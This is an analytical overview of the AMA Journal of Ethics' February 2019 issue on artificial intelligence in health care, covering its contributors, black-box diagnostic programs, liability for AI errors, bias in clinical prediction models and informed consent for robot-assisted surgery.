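# The AMA Journal of Ethics issue on artificial intelligence in health care (February 2019)

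## The issue, its editor and its contributors

*Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, the February 2019 issue of the AMA Journal of Ethics, contains twelve pieces by nineteen contributors on the ethical problems of using AI in diagnosis, treatment and medical training. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional association of physicians in the United States, published the issue online eight months after adopting its first policy on AI. The contributors wrote about programs whose workings nobody can understand, who is responsible for a program's mistakes, accuracy that differs between groups of patients, and how much physicians should explain to patients.

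### The journal

The AMA founded the journal in 1999 as *Virtual Mentor* and renamed it the *AMA Journal of Ethics* in February 2015. The AMA said the new name better reflected the subject matter and the publisher, and that the mission of giving practical guidance through cases and commentaries would stay the same. The journal was free to read, charged authors no fees and took no advertising. Matthew Wynia, a physician and bioethicist who once led the AMA's Institute for Ethics, said in Retraction Watch's *AMA ethics journal shutters after 26 years* that it "was never a money maker". By the journal's own count, its website received more than 3.1 million visits in 2024. The following year, its editor in chief, Audiey Kao (2025), announced in *Breaking Bad News* that it would publish nothing new after December 2025.

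Each monthly issue had a single theme, which a trainee usually proposed. Karel-Bart Celie, a student who edited an issue in 2016, explained in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Student-Edited AMA Publication Examines Ethical Consults* that every fall the journal invited medical students and residents (physicians in specialty training) to apply to edit an issue. Successful applicants solicited articles from experts and put the issue together with the editorial staff. The AMA Journal of Ethics' *Thanks to our past Editorial Fellows and Senior Editorial Fellows* lists second-year medical students, surgical residents and some established academics. An issue's coverage therefore depended a good deal on one person's interests and contacts.

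The journal had covered AI before 2019. Its September 2018 issue on precision health, edited by Jason Batten, then a medical student at Stanford, included pieces on machine learning and on oversight of software that advises clinicians. Several of the 2019 articles link to these pieces.

The AMA paid for the journal, but the editor in chief, Kao, had full authority over its content. The AMA's Code of Medical Ethics, by contrast, is official AMA policy. The journal's independence had limits, since Kao was also vice president of the AMA's Ethics Group.

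### Rigby's editorial

Michael J. Rigby, who edited the issue, was in the fifth year of a combined MD-PhD program at the University of Wisconsin. He was studying the mechanisms of neurodegenerative disease and hoped to become a neurologist and researcher. In his acknowledgements he thanked his mentor, David Luxton of the University of Washington, who studies health care technology and its ethics. Luxton is also an author in the issue, and three of the eleven works the editorial cites are his. Luxton had earlier written a book chapter on AI and mental health care with Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who are authors in the issue too. This connection is unsurprising because the journal worked largely by invitation. Luxton and the Andersons nonetheless differ sharply over how much it matters that a program's reasoning is hidden.

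Rigby (2019), in *Ethical Dimensions of Using Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, opens with a topical example, a program that "can now diagnose skin cancer more accurately than a board-certified dermatologist". He cites a 2017 *Nature* paper by Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, but its title describes the classification as "dermatologist-level", which means matching dermatologists rather than outperforming them. Three computer scientists in the same issue cite the paper more cautiously, as a success in telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones.

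Rigby grouped the articles under three themes:

- **Benefits against risks.** AI could make care faster and better, and could also threaten privacy, informed consent and patients' control over their own treatment. Rigby placed the three case commentaries and the study of biased predictions here.
- **Medical education.** One article deals with what to teach students who will work alongside AI, and another with virtual patients, the computer simulations on which students practice taking a history.
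- **Law and policy.** This theme takes in the articles on liability, on facial recognition and on the AMA's own policy.

The grouping is loose. Two of the case commentaries discuss responsibility for errors, as does the liability article, and the facial recognition article discusses consent as much as the commentary on a surgical robot does.

He closed by predicting that physicians will still be the ones who treat patients, however much AI changes health care. He gave no argument for this, and the prediction is weaker than it seems, because physicians can go on treating patients while programs take over large parts of their work. A few pages later, the Andersons are willing to let a program replace pathologists at spotting cancer cells if it becomes virtually perfect, so that the pathologists can do something else.

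Rigby also predicted that physicians would be dealing with AI in daily practice "in the near future". The AMA reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81% of physicians were using AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. The 2026 figure comes from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, in which 1,692 physicians described their own use in January and early February.

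The 81% figure may be too high. EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but 'deskilling' is a top concern* (2026) took it to mean physicians whose organization uses AI in some capacity, and compared the earlier 38% with the 72% who reported at least one known use. By either figure, the share has roughly doubled in three years. According to the AMA, the most common uses are summarizing medical research and writing up clinical care, which are more modest tasks than those the 2019 contributors had in mind.

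### The twelve pieces

Rigby wrote that the discussion would benefit greatly from physicians' input, but only one of the nineteen contributors, Steven Wartman, was a qualified physician. Rigby and Elisabeth Miller were still in medical school. The Andersons helped to establish machine ethics, the study of how machines might behave ethically. The contributors also include computer scientists, lawyers, educators and a museum's art educator. Four contributors worked for the AMA. The table lists all the pieces in the issue in their printed order.

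| Author | Profession | Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael J. Rigby | MD-PhD student | What ethical problems does AI bring to health care? | Many, and ethical guidance lags behind the technology |
| Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson | Computer scientist; philosopher | Should pathologists use a program that detects cancer? | Yes, with AI experts on the review board |
| David D. Luxton | Researcher in health technology and ethics | Should an oncologist consult IBM's Watson? | As an assistant, with its limits in view |
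| Daniel Schiff and Jason Borenstein | Doctoral student in AI and social policy; director of research ethics programs | What should a surgeon tell a patient who fears a robot? | Who does what, and what could go wrong |
| Steven A. Wartman and C. Donald Combs | Internist and sociologist; dean of a health professions school | What should medical schools teach now? | Managing knowledge and AI, probability, empathy |
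| C. Donald Combs and P. Ford Combs | Dean; bioinformatics graduate | What can virtual patients add to training? | Safe practice, with risks of bias and tampering |
| Hannah R. Sullivan and Scott J. Schweikart | Law student and lawyer, both on the AMA's staff | Can current injury law handle harm from AI? | No, it needs new doctrines |
| Irene Y. Chen, Peter Szolovits and Marzyeh Ghassemi | Computer scientists | Do predictions from clinical notes serve all groups equally well? | No, error rates differ, most consistently by insurance type |
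| Nicole Martinez-Martin | Bioethics researcher with a law degree | What does facial recognition in health care require? | Consent, checks for bias, better privacy protection |
| Elliott Crigger and Christopher Khoury | AMA ethics policy director; AMA strategy executive | What does the AMA ask of health care AI? | Sound, transparent tools that support clinicians' judgment |
| Sam Anderson-Ramos | Art museum educator | What can artists' use of machines teach medicine? | AI will complicate both pursuits |
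| Elisabeth Miller | Medical student | What makes us human as machinery replaces body parts? | A drawing that leaves the question open |

The pieces by the Andersons, by Luxton and by Schiff and Borenstein follow a format the journal calls "case and commentary", in which the editorial staff invent a clinician and a patient with a problem, and an outside author responds. The cases involve real products: a cancer-detection program from Google, IBM's Watson, and the Mazor Renaissance system, which guides the placement of tools in spine surgery. The format connects the ethical discussion to a decision someone has to make at work. It also requires the commentator to work from the facts the staff supply, though the Andersons use the last part of their commentary to correct the case's description of Google's program.

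Only Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi contributed original research, an analysis of hospital notes. The other authors take their figures from published work, and these figures should be read with care. For instance, Sullivan and Schweikart cite a report from Tata Consultancy Services that 86% of "provider organizations, technology vendors, and life science companies" used some form of AI. That figure combines hospitals with the companies that sell them technology, so it is a poor guide to physicians' use of AI in 2019.

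Every piece carries a notice that its views are not necessarily those of the AMA. The notice matters most in the articles by AMA staff. Crigger, who presents the AMA's policy with Khoury, was secretary to its Council on Ethical and Judicial Affairs, which maintains the Code of Medical Ethics. Sullivan and Schweikart worked for the same council, and Schweikart was also the journal's legal editor. All of them declared no conflicts of interest.

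The issue ends with two art pieces. Anderson-Ramos, of the Art Institute of Chicago, points out that artists have long relied on machines, beginning with the camera obscura, a device that projects an image for the artist to trace. His main example is Andy Warhol's *Big Electric Chair*, a screen print of a news photograph. The green image sits visibly askew on the linen, which makes its mechanical origin obvious. He then turns to surgery and asks who, or what, should be held responsible when the use of AI leads to a death. Miller's *Technological Transformation*, in watercolor pencil and black pen, shows a brain turning into computer circuits and neck muscles turning into cables, pumps and wires.

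The AMA Journal of Ethics (2019) released an accompanying podcast on February 1, an interview with Khoury and Kimberly Lomis about how medical education should adapt to AI. Lomis is a physician, and the AMA later introduced her as its vice president for medical education innovations (*Application of Artificial Intelligence in medical education*).

### The terms the authors share

The contributors use "AI" broadly. Rigby includes machine learning, natural language processing and robotics. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from a large set of examples, so no programmer has to write them. Crigger and Khoury follow the AMA in preferring the term "augmented intelligence", by which they mean tools designed to assist human judgment rather than replace it.

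A **clinical decision support system** is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. In the AMA Journal of Ethics, Luxton describes how one such system, Watson, works. It stores a large amount of medical literature, health records and test results. A physician enters the patient's symptoms and other relevant factors. Watson identifies the important items, searches the patient's data for relevant clinical and hereditary history, then forms hypotheses and tests them against its stored information. It returns a ranked list of recommendations, each with a score for how well the evidence supports it, and the physician decides what to do with them.

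**Automation bias** is people's tendency to rely too much on a program's output once they are used to it. In the pathology case, the staff worry that someone accustomed to the program's help will overlook cancerous cells it has failed to mark. In their reply, the Andersons describe a slightly different problem, in which a professional becomes complacent after handing the job over to the program. The staff's version is more useful for most of the issue because nearly all its authors assume that a clinician will keep checking the result.

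The **black-box problem** is that users, and often developers, cannot tell how a program got from its input to its output. It arises especially with neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simulated neurons and adjust the connections between them during training. Sullivan and Schweikart give the example of a network that classifies a tumor on a brain scan using a complex pattern found in earlier data. The classification depends on the behavior of thousands of simulated neurons, and the network cannot produce an explanation that a physician could check.

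Schiff and Borenstein extend the term further, to any system too complex for its users to understand, including Mazor's proprietary image recognition software. This broader usage groups together obstacles that need different remedies. A company can disclose a trade secret and a hospital can train its surgeons, but a neural network may remain just as hard to interpret afterward.

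## Black-box programs and responsibility for errors

### When a program's reasoning matters

In the case that the journal's staff wrote for Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, a pathologist wants her hospital to try a Google program that looks for breast cancer in images of lymph nodes. Her patient, Ms J, has had a lump removed from her breast, and the surgeon took out four lymph nodes to see whether the cancer had spread. The program is a neural network and therefore a black box. The Andersons argue in the AMA Journal of Ethics that this hardly matters. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

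1. Finding cancer is a factual task, because the cancer cells are either there or not.
2. Patients therefore care only about how well the program finds them.
3. Suppose the program improved until its success rate was virtually 100%, with pathologists far behind.
4. Patients would then have no reason to mind that nobody understood it, and it could replace pathologists at this job.

The Andersons do not extend this to every program. If a self-driving car has to swerve toward one person or another, they think it would be unacceptable not to know why it swerved the way it did.

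The distinction is sensible, though pathology is less clear-cut than they suggest, because correctly marking a cancer cell does not settle how to treat the patient. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) explains that treatment depends on the size of the cancer deposit in the lymph node. Patients who had no drug treatment before surgery generally need more treatment if the deposit is larger than 0.2 mm, but not if the node holds only isolated tumor cells.

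The assumption of near-perfect success is a bigger problem. It almost guarantees the conclusion, because a program that never fails leaves no failures to understand. The program in the case has a sensitivity of 92.4%, so it misses about one in thirteen real tumors. A pathologist who relies on it needs to know where those misses are likely to be.

The Andersons do consider this lower figure. They want assurance that the program was trained on data from women of diverse ages and races, and they want it to detect more cancer than human pathologists do. They also suggest that pathologists could study the cells the program marks to work out what they have in common. Pathologists might learn something this way, but they would learn little about the cells the program does not mark.

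A program's sensitivity measured in one place may not hold in another, so a hospital that knows only the original figure could trust the program too much. Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, took a similar program, which a Dutch group had trained on slides from five centers, and tested it on slides from a Swedish hospital. The score was the average share of tumors the program found at six different rates of false alarms. It was 0.838 on the original test slides, 0.744 on the Swedish hospital's slides of the same kind, and 0.503 on slides of lymph nodes from a more extensive operation, although the margin of error for the last score was very wide.

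The Andersons' fallback is to have the pathologist and the program work together, since they may make different mistakes. The trial by van Dooijeweert and colleagues gives this some support. At a Dutch university hospital, pathologists using a commercial program found 8 of 10 micrometastases (deposits of up to 2 mm, but larger than isolated tumor cells) on ordinary slides, while pathologists without it found 7 of 14. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomize the specimens. In one specimen, the pathologist overlooked tumor cells that the program had outlined, so the two together can still miss what one would catch alone. On its own, the program found 23 of 24 micrometastases but only 8 of 18 cases of isolated tumor cells.

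### The figures behind the cancer case

The Andersons end by correcting the staff's account of Google's program. Google had not released it for clinical use. The human sensitivity of 73.2% came from one pathologist working on one set of slides, so it is a poor guide to how pathologists in general perform. The case also describes a program that learns from its mistakes as people use it, but Yun Liu, a developer of Google's program, told the Andersons that the trained program was "frozen" because stable and reproducible results are critical in health care.

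The Andersons' last correction concerns false positives, the places the program marks as cancer when there is none. The case treats the rate as unknown. The Andersons reply that it is known and negligible, "less than 0.0001% per slide", and explain this as 8 false positives among the 100,000 small image patches that make up a slide. But 8 in 100,000 is 0.008%, eighty times their figure. They probably calculated the fraction, 0.00008, and added a percent sign without multiplying by 100.

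The original paper, *Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images* (Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues, 2017), reports the 92.4% sensitivity at an average of eight false positives per tumor-free slide. A slide has a median of 90,000 patches, so the false-positive rate per patch is about 0.009%.

Even the corrected percentage is too reassuring, because pathologists read slides, not patches. If Ms J's four nodes were all healthy and each filled one slide, the program would mark an average of 32 places without cancer. These false alarms are tolerable if the program assists a pathologist, who can dismiss them fairly quickly, but they would be a serious problem if it replaced the pathologist.

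The pathologist who found 73.2% of the tumors took 30 hours and marked no false positives, whereas Liu and colleagues measured the program's 92.4% at the most permissive of the six false-alarm rates they used for scoring. In judging whether a whole slide contained any cancer, the program and the pathologist scored about the same, at roughly 97% on a standard measure of how well a reader separates slides with tumors from slides without. The program was better at finding each separate tumor, and most of those it missed were small.

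By the time the issue appeared, the Google team had improved on these results. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Breast Cancer Nodal Metastasis Detection* (2019), published online in October 2018, describes a version that detected 91% of tumors with one false positive per patient. The paper, subtitled "Insights Into the Black Box for Pathologists", offers pathologists a framework for judging such a program much as they judge the antibody stains that color tumor cells. This partly supports the Andersons, because a pathologist can rely on a stain without understanding all its chemistry, as long as she knows how often it gives misleading results and in what kind of tissue.

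Companies now sell programs for this task, but *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA*, a study of one such program, describes clinical adoption as limited, partly because of concerns about trust. The Andersons asked whether patients would mind an opaque program, but clinicians have to decide whether to use one.

### Watson and the duty to explain

Luxton takes nearly the opposite view of opacity, but he is discussing a program used for a harder task. In his case, a patient with leukemia is getting worse after several weeks of chemotherapy. Her oncologist has read that doctors in Tokyo used IBM's Watson to diagnose a rare leukemia, and wonders whether to consult it. Luxton argues that both developers and users must understand the basis on which such a system works, or at least be able to explain it. Otherwise, Watson's output may conflict with a physician's judgment, and she will have no way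 to tell which is right. He suggests requiring an audit trail that describes the decision process in at least a minimum level of detail.

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference in tasks. A pathologist can check whether a cell is cancerous by using a stain or asking a second pathologist. Nobody can check this way whether a treatment was the best one for a particular patient, because she cannot also receive the alternative, so the physician has to weigh the reasons for it instead. An audit trail would help with this only if it recorded reasons a physician could assess, such as the trials and test results behind a recommendation, rather than just a neural network's internal calculations.

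US law already contained a version of Luxton's demand. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

Luxton thinks Watson could expose physicians to liability whether or not they use it. A physician might follow its advice on a drug and ignore a warning sign in the patient's record, assuming Watson had taken it into account. Before anyone knows how much Watson helps, courts might also come to expect more of physicians who consult it. If such a system proves effective, he writes, failing to consult it could eventually be unethical and create liability. The Andersons similarly imagine a family suing a hospital for not using a program that would have caught the patient's cancer.

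Luxton is less careful when he says that physicians now face so much data that they would be "remiss not to consult" programs like Watson. His own article mentions a shortage of clinical trials and criticism that Watson had not lived up to its promises in cancer care. One of his safeguards, that developers restrict such systems to current clinical standards, is also awkward, since this oncologist wants a second opinion precisely because the standard treatment is not working.

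Watson did not last long enough for its use to become obligatory. According to TechTarget, a major hospital ended its work with the cancer treatment system, and other hospitals left in the following years. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics part of Watson Health, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The deal excluded the core Watson technology (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, 2022). The buyer, Francisco Partners (2022), completed the purchase that June and renamed the business Merative. None of the six product families it announced was a cancer treatment adviser. Merative still operates as a data business, and in 2025 its Truven division bought a firm that provides health analytics to employers (Merative, *Truven acquires Springbuk to help employers make better, faster healthcare decisions*, 2025).

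Watson's commercial failure shows the risk of telling physicians that they ought to consult a named product before trials have established its value, though it does not prove that Watson gave bad advice.

### The problem of many hands

When a program contributes to an error, the surgeon can point to the company, the company to the hospital's training, and the hospital to the surgeon. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands: so many people and organizations contributed to a harm that it is difficult to say who is responsible. Schiff and Borenstein (2019), in *How Should Clinicians Communicate With Patients About the Roles of Artificially Intelligent Team Members?*, discuss it alongside informed consent, in a case about a system that guides a spine surgeon's tools. They respond by giving each party its own duties:

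- Designers should document what they built and make it explainable as far as they can.
- Companies should set out the conditions in which the product works. They should also describe its likely errors, how serious these are and how they differ between groups of patients, even where the law does not require it.
- Physicians should learn the basics of the device and its errors, follow the company's instructions, and pass on relevant information to patients and colleagues.
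- Hospitals should train staff, set and monitor protocols, and arrange for physicians and programs to check each other's work.

The main responsibility could be the surgeon's if she ignored the instructions, or lie elsewhere if the company never gave adequate ones. This approach works well when only one party has failed. But suppose the company put the error rates in an appendix, the hospital gave an hour's training, and the surgeon misplaced a screw. Each has done part of its duty, and Schiff and Borenstein do not explain how to divide the blame. They present the list as a first step.

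The list is still useful because it makes some duties depend on others. Physicians have to know a device's error rates only "insofar as this information is available", so a company that discloses little reduces its customers' responsibility and increases its own.

### One misread mammogram

In *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, Sullivan and Schweikart (2019) turn from moral responsibility to tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone's wrongful act has injured them. Their example is a black-box program that helps to read a mammogram and gets the diagnosis wrong. If the program marks the image as clear, the radiologist agrees, and the tumor grows for another year, the patient has three main ways to seek compensation.

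She could sue the radiologist for negligence. The court would ask whether he met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable physician with the same expertise would have done in the circumstances. Other physicians would testify about this, and the answer would depend largely on customary practice, which may not be settled for a new kind of program.

She could also sue the hospital. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, but this claim fails if the radiologist acted reasonably. The hospital may itself be negligent, for example if it trained him badly.

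Her remaining option is a product liability claim against the program's maker, for a defect in manufacture, design or warnings. The design test that Sullivan and Schweikart quote is hard to meet because the risks must be so great, compared with the benefits, that no reasonable provider would prescribe the device to "any class of patients". A program that helps most women would not count as defective in design under this test, even if it served this patient badly.

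Sullivan and Schweikart see a more basic obstacle. They write that the learned intermediary doctrine prevents an injured patient from suing the maker directly, and they quote a 2013 law review article to the same effect. This overstates the doctrine, as their own explanation shows. The maker of a drug or device can meet its duty to warn by warning the physician, who is then responsible for informing the patient. If the company told radiologists that its program often missed tumors in dense breast tissue, the patient's claim about warnings would probably fail, but she could still sue if the company kept this from them. The doctrine also does not protect the company from claims about defective design or manufacture.

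In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law bars many state-law claims over medical devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Most AI devices reach the market by less demanding routes, which give their makers much weaker protection from such claims.

Sullivan and Schweikart also argue that product liability applies to a system's hardware but not its software, because software only informs a clinician who makes the final decision. Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product, but the argument was already weak for the mammogram example in 2019. The Cures Act's exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images, so a program that reads mammograms is a medical device for regulatory purposes.

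Their broadest argument is that a black-box program becomes more autonomous as it learns, until nobody controls it or can foresee what it will do. Negligence law depends on control and foresight, so the patient may be left with nobody to sue. The Andersons' correction about the frozen program limits this argument, because developers can test a frozen program before release and foresee that it will miss about 8% of tumors, even if they cannot predict which ones. The argument applies better to programs that keep changing in use.

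### Three ways to change the law

Sullivan and Schweikart describe three remedies. One is to make the program a legal person. Patients could then sue it for negligence, and it would carry insurance, possibly paid for by its users. The insurance would compensate the patient with the missed tumor, but a legislature could require insurance without making the program a legal person. Personhood might also weaken the maker's incentive to build a safer program.

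Under common enterprise liability, everyone involved in making and using the program would share the cost of an injury it caused, and the patient would not have to prove fault. This suits opaque programs because the patient may be unable to find out what went wrong. She would still have to show that the program's error caused her injury, and careful hospitals would pay along with careless ones. Sundholm (2025) revives the proposal as a complement to more flexible regulation. Sie (2025), in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, objects that such proposals extend tort law beyond its proper bounds.

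The most modest remedy, borrowed from the legal scholar Nicholson Price, changes the standard of care. Hospitals and clinicians would have a duty to evaluate a black-box program and validate its results before relying on it. The patient's lawyer could then ask whether the hospital had tested the program on its own mammograms, which is much easier to answer than why a neural network missed one tumor. The Swedish results are a good argument for such a duty, because local testing revealed a drop in performance that the original score had not shown. The duty would not help a patient harmed by an error in a program that the hospital had tested properly. Testing might also be expensive for small hospitals.

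Sullivan and Schweikart conclude that new legal solutions "such as AI personhood or common enterprise liability" are necessary. They do not explain why the duty to validate would be insufficient, and that duty fits the evidence on these programs better than personhood does. Schweikart (2021) returned to all three remedies as ways the law might evolve.

### Liability law in 2025 and 2026

Other scholars are less ready to give up on existing law. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, examines whether AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for established doctrines to handle it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts adapt negligence step by step for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. One step would be to borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a court infer a defect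 from the way a product failed. This could help when a program does something bizarre, but it would help less with the mammogram, since even good programs and radiologists miss some tumors.

US courts have so far given physicians little direct guidance. *Medical malpractice liability in large language model artificial intelligence* relies on older rulings about other kinds of outside medical advice, and treats cases about language models as still to come. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says accountability is shifting for physicians, hospitals and manufacturers, and warns that the uncertainty could slow safe adoption.

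State legislatures have begun to address responsibility for AI errors. Texas Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, allows clinicians to use AI in diagnosis but requires them to review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI program can no longer defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

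The view that software is not a product has also weakened. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed. The ruling does not bind other courts, and the chatbot was not a medical tool.

The European Union settled the question with its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which expressly covers software, including AI. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. A patient must prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided she shows that it is likely. She could therefore win without anyone working out how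 the program reached its answer. A missed tumor would not be enough on its own to prove a defect, because the test is whether the program is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. A claim against the radiologist for poor care would still fall under national law.

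## Bias, informed consent and the patient-physician relationship

### An experiment on clinical notes

A program that is accurate on average can still make more mistakes with some groups of patients than with others. In *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019) looked for such gaps in the issue's only experiment. They trained programs on clinicians' notes about patients. One predicted whether an intensive care patient would die in the hospital, and another whether a psychiatric patient would be readmitted within 30 days.

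The intensive care notes came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and dated from 2001 to 2012. The researchers kept only the 25,879 stays that lasted more than 48 hours, and they left out discharge summaries, which can reveal how a stay ended. The psychiatric data set was much smaller, with 4,214 notes from 3,202 patients at a New England hospital. The researchers also had each patient's race, gender and insurance type, and used insurance as a stand-in for socioeconomic status.

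The procedure was the same for both programs:

1. The researchers turned each note into a list of numbers, one for each of the 5,000 most frequent words. A word counted for more if it was common in that note and rare in the others.
2. They trained the program on a random 80% of the data. It used logistic regression, a standard method that gives every word a weight and combines the weights into a probability.
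3. They tested it on the other 20% and recorded the share of wrong predictions in each group of patients.
4. They did this 50 times with new random splits, to separate lasting differences from accidents of a single split.

Both programs used logistic regression, whose weights anyone can read, so neither was a black box. A transparent program can still make more errors for some groups than for others.

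The intensive care program had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.84. This is the probability that it assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Adding age, race, gender and insurance raised the AUC only to 0.85. Psychiatric readmission was harder to predict, perhaps because it depends on factors the data did not cover, such as housing and work.

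| Comparison | Deaths in intensive care | Psychiatric readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Error rates differed between groups | Highest for Black patients, but not statistically significant |
| Gender | Higher for women | Higher for women, but not statistically significant |
| Insurance | Higher for publicly insured patients | Higher for privately insured patients |

The finding on race in intensive care comes from an earlier paper on the same stays, by Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*

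The researchers also grouped the words in the notes into 50 topics and compared how prominent each topic was for different groups of patients. Kidney problems were about four times as prominent in Black patients' intensive care notes as in white patients'. In the psychiatric notes, psychosis was more prominent for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, and anxiety for white patients. Chen and colleagues think these patterns reflect known clinical findings, but notes record what clinicians thought as well as what patients had. Psychosis could be more prominent in a group's notes because more of those patients have it, or because clinicians are quicker to see it in them. The researchers also suggest that lung disease is more prominent in women's notes because physicians underdiagnose it in women, which seems backward, since underdiagnosis should make it less prominent.

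### What the error rates can show

The program made more errors for publicly insured patients in intensive care and for privately insured patients in the psychiatric hospital. In both settings, these were the patients for whom the outcome was more common. Publicly insured patients were more likely to die in intensive care, and privately insured patients were more likely to return to the psychiatric hospital.

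Error rates could differ between groups without any bias. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 privately insured patients, of whom 5% die, and 1,000 publicly insured patients, of whom 10% die. A useless program that predicts that everyone will survive makes 50 errors in the first group and 100 in the second. Its error rate is twice as high for the publicly insured, although it makes the same prediction for every patient.

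Real programs do better than this, but the effect remains. Predicting whether a patient will die is much harder when the risk is 40% than when it is 2%. Even a program that got everyone's risk exactly right would usually make more errors in the sicker group. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that accurate predictions can be expected to produce such gaps when risk differs between groups. They also warn against forcing the error rates to match, since that can mean classifying low-risk people in one group as high-risk.

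Differences in baseline death rates probably don't fully explain the differences in the program's errors. In the 2018 paper, patients whose race was recorded as "other" had both the highest death rate (18.4%) and the most errors, and Hispanic patients had the lowest death rate (10.3%) and the fewest errors, which fits that explanation. But the program's error rates for Black and Hispanic patients were very different, even though Black patients died at almost the same rate (10.9%) as Hispanic patients.

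Settling the matter requires counting missed deaths and false alarms separately. When Chen, Johansson and Sontag did this for race, most groups' margins of error overlapped. Asian patients stood out, with more false alarms and fewer missed deaths, though there were only 583 of them. The 2019 article compares only total errors by insurance, so a reader cannot tell whether the program was missing deaths among publicly insured patients or raising too many false alarms about them. A missed death might leave a patient without treatment, whereas a false alarm might lead to an unnecessary test.

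Chen and colleagues mention the baseline rates but explain the gap differently. They suggest that notes work better for the group that uses a setting more regularly, meaning publicly insured patients in intensive care and privately insured patients in the psychiatric hospital. But the program had higher error rates for those two groups, and the rates should have been lower if the notes worked better for them.

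Insurance is also a poor measure of wealth here. Public insurance in the United States includes Medicare, which covers most people over 65 regardless of income. Atrial fibrillation and pacemakers, both more common in old age, were more prominent in the notes of publicly insured patients, so age may explain some of the difference between insurance groups.

Readmission has a further problem that death does not, because a patient who relapses but stays away from the hospital counts as a success. The researchers suspect that publicly insured patients may not come to a psychiatric hospital unless their situation is dire. If so, the program learns to predict who comes back rather than who gets ill again. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias. Comparing error rates cannot reveal it because the errors are measured against the same faulty record.

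The experiment is still useful, because a gap in error rates is a good reason to look further. The 2018 paper offers a way to do so by splitting the gap into three parts. If a program was trained on too few patients from a group, the developers need data from more of them. If the notes leave out something that matters for that group, the hospital has to collect other information, because more notes of the same kind won't help. If the method is too simple to fit the group, the developers should try another. Among cancer patients, for example, error rates ranged from about 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "other". The researchers estimated that more data would not reduce these errors and recommended adding laboratory results and fuller patient histories. This approach is much more useful than the 2019 article's closing advice that clinicians and AI work together to find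 the sources of bias.

### Bias in newer clinical AI

Researchers can test the language models behind chatbots differently, by giving a model the same case twice, changing only the patient's race or sex, and seeing whether the answer changes. Baseline rates cannot distort the comparison because the two patients are otherwise identical.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on 56 written cases of patients in pain, stating the patient's race and sex in some versions and only hinting at them with a name in others. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The results for pain ratings were precise enough to rule out a difference of even one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids were less precise, so the study could have missed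 a modest bias in prescribing.

The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. For the same white male patients, the share of answers recommending the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital concerned about unequal pain treatment would therefore also need to consider which model it buys.

Models also change their answers when asked the same question again. Young and Matthews argue that researchers should measure this instability before calling a difference bias. In an earlier audit of emergency triage, they found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. Another group they cite found that clinical models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when the prompt stayed the same. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. The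 lower triage figures could be mostly noise, but the highest is hard to explain that way.

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) is less reassuring, finding that current models show "stable, model-specific sex biases". It examines how models interpret clinical information and when they will assign a patient a sex. These tasks differ from rating pain, and a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. Tests on written cases also cannot show whether a program predicts outcomes equally well for different groups of real patients, which is what Chen and colleagues studied.

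### Mr K refuses the robot

A patient deciding whether to accept a device might reasonably want to know how well it works for people like him. In Schiff and Borenstein's case, Mr K has a herniated disc pressing on a nerve at the base of his spine, and he asks his surgeon, Dr L, whether the operation could paralyze him. She says it is relatively safe with the Mazor guidance system, which she has used in more than 30 operations like his. "I don't want a robot doing my surgery," Mr K says. "I want you to do it all."

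Informed consent requires a physician to give a competent patient the relevant information and let him choose freely. This information normally includes the purpose of the treatment, its benefits and risks, and the alternatives. Schiff and Borenstein think the physician should disclose more when the treatment involves an AI device. In their view, Dr L should explain the basic technology, which parts of the operation she and the device will each do, and the harm that either could cause. She should also tell Mr K about studies comparing the system with human surgeons, since her own 30 operations are limited evidence.

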